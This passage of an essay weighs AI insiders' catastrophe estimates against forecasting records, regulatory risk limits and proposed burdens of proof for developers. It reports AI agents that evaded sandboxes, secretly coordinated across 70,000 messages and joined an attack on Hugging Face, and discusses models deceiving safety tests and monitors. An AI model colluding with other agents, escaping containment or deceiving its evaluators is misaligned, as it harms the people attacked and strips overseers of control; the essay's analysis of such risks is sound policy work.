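On interests, Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have backed better drugs, but a reader would be wise to trust their favourable results less. By the same reasoning, an unfavourable result from a company's own study deserves extra attention, because the funding made it less likely.

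AI researchers have a financial incentive to believe that AI will soon be enormously powerful, since the value of their shares depends on it. They also have an incentive to believe that it will turn out all right, since otherwise they would have to think about giving up a well-paid and admired job. These incentives may lead them to overestimate the speed of progress and underestimate the danger. A company scientist who still puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% might well give a higher figure if she worked elsewhere.

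That effect is hard to measure, and it may be weaker at a company that rewards worrying. Readers can reasonably give an insider's pessimism somewhat more weight because of her pay, but not double her estimate.

A separate problem is that developers' staff are self-selected. People who expect powerful AI are more likely to apply to a frontier developer than people who think it is overrated, and they also have more reason to fear it. But people who find the risk intolerable never apply, or they leave. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon resigned with a warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of its race.

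In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 200 put it at 15% and 100 put it at 50%. Ten per cent of the first group and 40% of the other two join a frontier developer, which brings in 70 people at 2%, 80 at 15% and 40 at 50%. Thirty of those at 50% then leave. The median estimate among the remaining 160 is 15%, compared with 2% among the original thousand, even though nobody has seen a secret test result or changed their mind. With slightly different numbers, the median inside the company could have stayed at 2%.

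Real selection can be at least as strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the median attendee's answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The question was worded a little differently and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend. The audience did not need access to unreleased models to reach estimates higher than Amodei's.

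Selection can't explain why a person's view changes after joining a company, so changes of mind are more informative than the company's average view. Amodei became convinced in 2026 that development had to slow down, and Christiano more than doubled his one-year estimate within three months of becoming a director of OpenAI. These examples call for some caution, because an insider who became less worried would have had little reason to announce it. Outsiders with only public evidence were also revising their views of AI in the same direction that year.

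### How the forecasts have scored

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence available to a layperson. Someone without training can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Laypeople can now check many forecasts of AI progress from 2022 to 2025 in the same way.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

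| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

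The experts' advantage is probably closer to the two- to fourfold difference on each question than to the figure of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them assumes that the questions are independent, but rapid progress in language models drove all four results.

The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may generally expect their own technology to advance quickly, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual forecaster was no more accurate than a forecast of no change.

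Most AI company leaders didn't take part in the tournament, but *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes them in an informal comparison of 18 months of predictions. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on a forecasting panel, judged that superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

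Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected it. The AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

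*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, is harsher on the leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one about a mathematics gold medal had come true. The failed predictions include Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The site also marks a forecast as failed whether it comes true a year late or never, so its results are compatible with Todd's view that the leaders were right about the direction but expected things too soon.

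These scores are good evidence that insiders' forecasts of technical progress deserve attention, but much weaker evidence that their forecasts of catastrophe do. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their concern about long-term risks were all close to zero, so nobody can yet use accuracy to decide between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

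### What outside forecasters expect in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and people from the AI industry, so it isn't wholly independent of the companies. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the organisers can see who changes their mind. Most forecasts in the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

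Some of those forecasts soon looked slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. It asked for forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The panellists had also slightly raised their estimates of AI's importance since the previous summer.

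In the next survey, in May and June, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Amodei, though he specified neither the event nor the date. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years is a better comparison. The experts gave a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies over a longer period, by 2050.

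The same post introduces forecasts by four leading AI models, whose median was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their median for the next 12 months was only 0.01%, about a thousandth of Christiano's figure, though he was estimating the chance of an AI takeover, which might not kill a tenth of humanity within the year. AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well they forecast less ordinary ones. The models have also learned from much of the same writing as the human experts, so by Goldman's standard they are hardly an independent check.

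| Forecasters | Asked in | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |
| Panel experts, assuming rapid progress by 2030 | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
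| Four AI models | 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12.3% |

Outside experts can also give very different answers about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds of questions. They judged that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. An outcome could count as catastrophic with as little as $100 billion in losses, so these estimates don't support a 10% chance of extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one such outcome would be about 85%.

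LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. They gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together those figures imply only about a 15% chance by 2031. The 18 risks overlap, which explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Outsiders' estimates, like insiders', are therefore not measurements.

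### How much weight to give an insider

An insider's estimate of catastrophic risk combines a judgement about how soon extremely capable AI will exist with a judgement about how likely it is to lead to disaster. Insiders have a decent record of predicting AI's progress but no record of predicting whether it will end in disaster, so it makes sense to treat the two judgements differently.

One set of LEAP questions makes this possible, because it covers what experts would forecast if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. That is close to what many insiders expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on this assumption the median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2050 rose from 2% to 5%, and by 2100 from 5% to 10%. On the assumption that AI would be only a capable assistant, the probabilities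 were 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.

Someone who trusts insiders about the speed of progress, and the panel about everything else, would therefore put the risk at about 5% by 2050. That is two and a half times the panel's ordinary forecast but at most half of Hubinger's estimate, which covers a much shorter period and a worse event. Timing explains only part of the gap, so the rest must come from different views about whether people could control such systems, how deadly a failure would be and how society would respond. The panel's question also leaves out a loss of control that kills few people, the outcome some insiders fear most.

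Insiders know something useful about whether people could control such systems, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence should raise outsiders' estimates. But his opinion on how governments or armies would react deserves no more weight than any other thoughtful person's. An estimate somewhat above 5% by 2050 seems a fair response to the insiders' testimony. Adopting 10% or 25% because an insider said it would assume he has knowledge he hasn't shown.

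*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 philosophy paper, is more pessimistic and argues that comparing rival experts won't reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified belief. AI illustrates the difficulty: the debates were a draw, the experts who agree aren't independent, prizewinners disagree, pay and selection may bias experts in several directions, and the track records cover the wrong question.

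Goldman's standard example of someone in this position is a juror, who has to decide from what the witnesses say in court. Unlike a juror, a legislator or regulator can ask for the evidence behind the estimate. A developer could publish all its results on dangerous capabilities, including the tests its models failed, and a log of incidents showing how long each went unnoticed. It could release a monthly record of how much of its research is done by AI. It could also write down dated forecasts for outsiders to score later, or pay someone independent to survey its staff every year and keep surveying those who leave. Once outsiders had this information, the insider's percentage would add much less to what they knew.

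Some of the results would be dangerous to publish because they might help somebody build a weapon, but the developer could show them in confidence to a group like LEAP and ask for new forecasts. If the panel's forecast of 2% by 2050 rose towards 10%, the insiders would turn out to have had good reasons that the public couldn't see. If it hardly moved, the insiders' higher estimates would mostly reflect judgements about matters they have no special knowledge of.

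## How large a burden an uncertain estimate can support

Nobody can check an estimate of about 5% by 2050, even if it was reached by weighing the insiders' testimony. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should leave such estimates out of their decisions. If they are right, neither Hubinger's 10% nor a cautiously reduced version of it can justify putting a burden on anybody.

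### Why the numbers may be worthless

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that stops a company from releasing a model takes something away from the company and its customers, so it should be able to give reasons that a reasonable opponent could accept. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because the odds don't restrict anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

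One way to estimate a risk is to count how often the event happened in similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these provides much evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

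With a good theory, people can estimate the risk of an event they have never observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists can work out how often such large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI, however, depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

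That leaves personal judgement as the basis for an estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the forecasters gave and found mostly speculation that anybody might offer. In one scenario, an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

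People usually judge forecasters by their calibration, meaning whether events a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this doesn't work for very rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. It would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another. A good record on elections or benchmarks therefore can't show whether a forecaster's 1% should have been one in a million.

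In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still see a use for forecasts of AI's performance or its economic effects, because people can check those against what happens. They also accept policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk.

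In April 2025 they developed this into an essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research on risks and requiring incident reports, and to make society more resilient. Limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would, in their view, concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences. They also expect ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access to keep AI under control. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against that last claim, though they could fairly reply that OpenAI should have built a better sandbox.

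### Allowing for an error of a hundredfold

Applying a safety limit requires less precision than making a forecast. A driver who knows only that his lorry weighs between twenty and forty tonnes can tell that it is too heavy for a bridge with a three-tonne limit.

Hubinger's estimate of 10% in ten years is about 1% a year if the risk is constant. If he has exaggerated a hundredfold, the risk is still about 1 in 10,000 a year. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gave that figure as the highest yearly risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public for the wider good of society. Even below that limit, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE treats a risk as broadly acceptable only at around 1 in a million a year.

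Both of those figures measure individual risk, the chance that one particular person dies. Regulators also limit societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. In a city of a million people, each person might have a one-in-a-million chance of dying every year from some industrial hazard. If the deaths are unrelated, about one person dies each year. If the hazard is an explosion that would kill everyone at once, almost every year passes without a death, but about once in a million years the whole city dies. Individual risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases.

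Human extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it is the same as the chance that it happens. An extinction risk can therefore meet a limit on individual risk and still be the worst possible case of societal risk.

The table compares published limits with Hubinger's estimate divided by a hundred and with the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose.

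| Regulator and event | Yearly limit | Hubinger's estimate ÷ 100 | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: one accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Half the limit | A quarter of the limit |
| HSE: a member of the public dies | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit | Half the limit |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation: accidents at a site kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times the limit | 5 times the limit |
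| HSE: broadly acceptable risk to an individual | 1 in 1 million | 100 times the limit | 50 times the limit |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a reactor accident promptly kills a given person living nearby | About 1 in 2 million | 200 times the limit | 100 times the limit |

The American figure comes from the commission's 1986 goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident of any kind.

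Both estimates pass HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people, but extinction would kill 160 million times as many. Regulators often lower the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Applied to extinction, that rule would allow it about once in 800 billion years. Nobody designed the rule for extinction, so the result only helps to show how lenient a limit of 1 in 5,000 is for it.

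Each nuclear limit applies to one site or reactor, while the estimates cover AI development worldwide. Divided equally among ten developers, the reduced version of Hubinger's estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year for each, the same as the limit for a British nuclear site. Hubinger also considers present models low-risk, so a yearly limit based on his view would restrict future models much more than those already on sale.

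### If the estimate contains no information

Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would think if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. If a landing would kill everyone, a hundredth of that estimate would still be eight times HSE's limit for risk to the public, but it would not justify building shelters. An invented number divided by a hundred is still invented. If Hubinger's 10% is also invented, the comparison with nuclear safety fails completely.

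So it matters how confident a regulator can be that the estimate is worthless. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that Hubinger is about right and a 99% chance that there is no danger at all. Her estimate is then a hundredth of his, which is exactly HSE's limit. For it to fall to the broadly acceptable level, she would have to be 99.99% sure that he is wrong, and most people are at least that sure that the claim about aliens is wrong.

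It is hard to be so sure about AI. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Some ran experiments that put their own test scores at risk because the results might help the group. This is evidence about how AI agents behave when developers lose track of them, though it doesn't establish a 10% chance of extinction. The alien forecast has no comparable evidence to support it.

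The regulator's 1% is as subjective as the estimate she is correcting, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, but a government that refuses to use subjective probabilities can't declare the risk tolerable either. A reader commenting on their essay similarly asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor also implied a rough threshold of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put an optimist's figure at around 0.015%.

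In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that little empirical evidence supports the probabilities, but he offers policymakers additional ways to handle uncertainty. For example, a regulator could ask a developer which test results would make it stop, and get a useful answer without any percentage.

If neither side can support its estimate, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. Advocates of restrictions can answer that exposing eight billion people to a risk they never accepted also limits those people's freedom. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers requiring developers to get everyone's informed consent, as doctors get a patient's. He concludes that this can't work, since one refusal would block any large project, but he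 thinks the companies still need some form of democratic consent. He also wants developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that nobody should impose burdens on others without good reasons. That principle can support putting the burden of proof on either side, depending on whether the restrictions or the risk seems worse.

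### Agreeing on the danger but not on the rule

Conceding that the risk is too high means conceding that something should change, but a p(doom) is little help in deciding which rule to adopt. As another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained, the danger from an asteroid has an obvious baseline, which is what happens if people do nothing. If people do nothing about AI, nobody builds it and there is no danger. To judge a rule, a legislator needs to know how much it would change the risk, and hardly any of the well-known percentages come with an estimate of that change.

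People who give similar warnings propose quite different burdens for developers. The lightest proposals would only require a developer to disclose what it does and knows. Heavier ones would require it to produce evidence by testing its models or letting others test them. The heaviest would require it to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, or even before training it.

Until 2026 Amodei mostly supported disclosure. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation modelled on aviation. Under his proposal, outside testers would check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

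His September essay had a three-step plan:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Parts of this need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
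3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours. As Franzen points out, the step doesn't require Anthropic to pause or slow anything. Evaluators who see a dangerous training run can report it but can't stop it.

Amodei's five principles for legislation, published in November, go further. They include risk assessments before training, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that governments should be able to block both releases and internal training runs that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". In June he had written that regulators should block models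 that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that a model with unclear test results would have to wait. But the detailed proposal a few lines later let the government step in only after finding that the risk was unacceptable, and the November version does the same, so such a model could probably go ahead under either.

Hassabis proposed a new American standards body for AI two months before Amodei's September essay. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is "probably only a few short years away". Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that he modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers with industry funding and government oversight. The new body would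 examine frontier models before release. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The Decoder adds that the tests would start as voluntary and become mandatory later. A developer that dislikes its result can presumably release the model anyway while the tests are voluntary. Once they are mandatory, the size of the burden depends on whether an unclear result counts as a pass. The body might also be reluctant to fail products from the developers that fund it, so government oversight would have to be more than a formality.

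OpenAI asks more of itself than it has asked legislators to require. Its internal rule of September 2026 is close to a duty to prove safety before training, except that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that duty. Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the company's June request to Congress for a federal framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. The government would therefore produce much of the evidence, and the quoted request doesn't specify what happens to a model that does badly.

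Max Tegmark wants developers to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Compton approved the first nuclear test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. The story comes from a 1959 magazine interview, which gives the odds as three in a million. The physicists' later report, which Häggström quotes, was less reassuring than the story. It found the danger very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable".

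Tegmark's own figure is about 90%. It draws on experiments in which he and three students tested how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, the supervisor succeeded about half the time in a debating game and 9 to 14% of the time in the other three. These are real measurements, but it takes a long chain of assumptions to get from a game to the loss of control over a superintelligence. Of all the proposals, Tegmark's is the most exposed to Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, because it requires companies to produce the kind of number those two critics consider baseless. The burden is also fairly light, since a company that calculated 90% and published it would have done what he asked. Tegmark is relying on the public reaction for anything beyond that.

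| Proposal | What the developer must do | If the evidence is unclear | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Let outsiders watch and report | Work continues | Disclosure |
| Tegmark, 2025 | Calculate the chance of losing control | Work continues | Evidence |
| OpenAI's request to Congress, June 2026 | Undergo government evaluation | Work continues | Evidence |
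| Hassabis, July 2026 | Undergo tests before release, at first by choice | Depends on the body's rules | Evidence, possibly proof |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Assess risks and undergo mandatory tests | Work probably continues | Evidence, with a government veto |
| Häggström, 2025 | Demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small | The model stays unreleased | Proof before release |
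| OpenAI's internal rule, September 2026 | Justify a training run to senior leaders | One leader can stop the run | Proof before training, judged by the company |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Show that risks are below set limits | Work stops | Proof before proceeding |

Amodei's speed limits don't fit on the scale because they would apply regardless of the evidence about a particular model, just as a road speed limit applies even to a driver who can prove he is careful.

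Much of the disagreement is about whether careful engineering is enough. Amodei believes it can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If the theory is right, audits and a veto may be enough, since most developers will pass and inspectors can catch the careless ones. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, auditors can confirm that a company followed its procedures perfectly and still miss the danger.

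### What waiting would cost

A heavier burden of proof can also harm people by delaying cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, and a halt delays this by a year. The delay would then lead to 12 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the halt saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. That is a small reduction on Hubinger's estimate, from 10% to just below 9.85%.

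The answer changes if his estimate is a hundred times too high. The risk over ten years is then 0.1%, equivalent to eight million expected deaths, and a year's halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the danger entirely. The reduced estimate is at HSE's limit for risk to the public, so a regulator who accepted it could find the risk barely tolerable and still decide that a year's halt would lose too many lives. On these assumptions, a six-week delay would lead to about 1.4 million deaths and would be worth it if it removed about a sixth of the risk.

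The assumption of a fifth is a guess, and the calculation probably overstates the harm of waiting. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during a halt. Many of the people saved would be old and would gain fewer years than a child would lose in a catastrophe. The calculation also ignores everyone who would have been born later, which some philosophers consider most of the loss from extinction. However, advanced AI might also protect people from other disasters, such as pandemics, which would make waiting more harmful.

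The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a version of that last argument. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might help with them. Aaronson calls this his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them. A limit for each model therefore has to be far stricter than the total risk people are willing to accept.

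### A standard that nobody can meet yet

If a regulator did require proof that the risk of catastrophe from a model is below 1 in 10,000 a year, testing alone couldn't supply it. As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The developer would therefore need 30,000 trial years without a catastrophe.

Nuclear engineers can't run a new reactor for 30,000 years before licensing it either, so they estimate how often each pump, valve and backup generator fails and combine the results. If a plant has three independent safeguards and each fails one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. An AI developer could do the same calculation for a safety test, a monitor and a secure sandbox, but these may not fail independently, because a model clever enough to fool the test may well fool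 the monitor. If the first safeguard still fails one time in a hundred, but each later one fails half the time once the one before it has failed, all three fail together one time in 400. No developer can say with any confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

Häggström finds the tests circular because they are trustworthy only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, and they are partly meant to find out whether it would. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes plans for coping with a loss of control as "less developed" than those for cyberattacks, and lists ways to detect and shut down runaway systems as promising research directions.

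A strict standard would therefore mean a halt, at least for a while. Amodei opposes a halt, but he sees value in a slower pace now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been useless, because trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of the time was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive and act on their own, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That puts the burden of proof on those who doubt that AI can be built safely, whereas the strict standard would require Anthropic to stop until it had good evidence that somebody could do so.

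The insiders' estimates support the lighter burdens much more securely than the strict one. Tests, incident reports and embedded evaluators would cause few deaths and would be worth having even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high. A government veto is also fairly easy to justify if officials use it only when the results are bad. Justifying an open-ended halt to all frontier training would require an estimate much closer to the insiders' own, or a reason to give far more weight to future generations than to people who are ill now.

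A regulator could apply a halting default only to training runs that would go well beyond current models, which is where Hubinger thinks most of the danger lies. Developers would have to prove safety before starting such a run, but current models would stay in use and patients would keep their benefits. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and that they may then need stricter rules than he has proposed. Since nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce such a system, the stricter rule would have to be in force before the run begins.

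## Developers who disagree, and the penalty for speaking

A rule that covered every frontier developer would also bind companies whose leaders have never warned of a catastrophe, including some who think the idea is nonsense. Nobody can hold those companies to an admission they never made. If warnings only count against the people who give them, other developers may decide saying nothing is safer.

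### Why some people in the industry reject the warnings

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 and now works at his own company, AMI Labs, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did exactly what OpenAI had asked of them, and that they got out because their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable" and thinks many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

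METR found that some of those agents risked their own test scores to help the group, which doesn't seem much like following instructions. But even if LeCun is entirely right, he has given regulators a reason to act. If many labs can't build a secure sandbox, it seems fair to require them to show they have one before they test the next model in it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. On a podcast the same week, he dismissed Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, saying "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," as quoted by Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*. Hinton more or less agrees, since he calls such estimates wild guesses. But Huang's 0% has no better basis, and it covers only the next few years. Huang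 also called the doomers' track record "horrible". Nobody has a track record, good or bad, of predicting AI catastrophes, and the people who expected AI to advance quickly have mostly forecast its progress better than those who didn't.

Huang does think safety matters. He regards it as a job for engineers and wants companies to answer for their failures under existing law. He suspects that the people who warn about AI have another motive: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." That would be a good reason to refuse them immunity from lawsuits, but a weaker reason to refuse new safety rules, because liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

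Andrew Ng, who suspects large companies of using fear to suppress free models, tested GPT-4 in December 2023. He gave it a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. Over many attempts, GPT-4 never called the function and suggested things like a publicity campaign instead. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-4 but has little bearing on later models, which can often tell when someone is testing them.

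Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French company that makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, quotes several of his objections. He thinks warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics", and that big companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would lock out smaller competitors. He worries more about AI's influence on how people think and vote. In 2024 he complained that the debate about existential risk is "ill defined and has little scientific evidence".

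These men have commercial reasons for their opinions, just as the people who warn do. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales, and strict release rules would hurt Mistral more than companies that keep their models private. Access to unreleased systems matters too. LeCun, Huang and Ng probably see fewer of them than Hubinger does, because they don't run companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Mensch is most like the leaders of the invented company Doubter, who know the case for expecting catastrophe and think it is wrong.

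### Denial, distance and silence

A company that gives no warning may think the danger is imaginary, think it is real but far off, or not talk about it. Critics tend to treat these cases as the same, although they put a company in quite different positions when someone proposes a rule.

In a 2024 interview, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it made sense to worry about biological weapons but put deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (July 2025). He conceded quite a lot by disputing only when the danger would arrive. Someone with that view has little reason to oppose a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a stated level of ability, because he expects the rule not to affect him for years.

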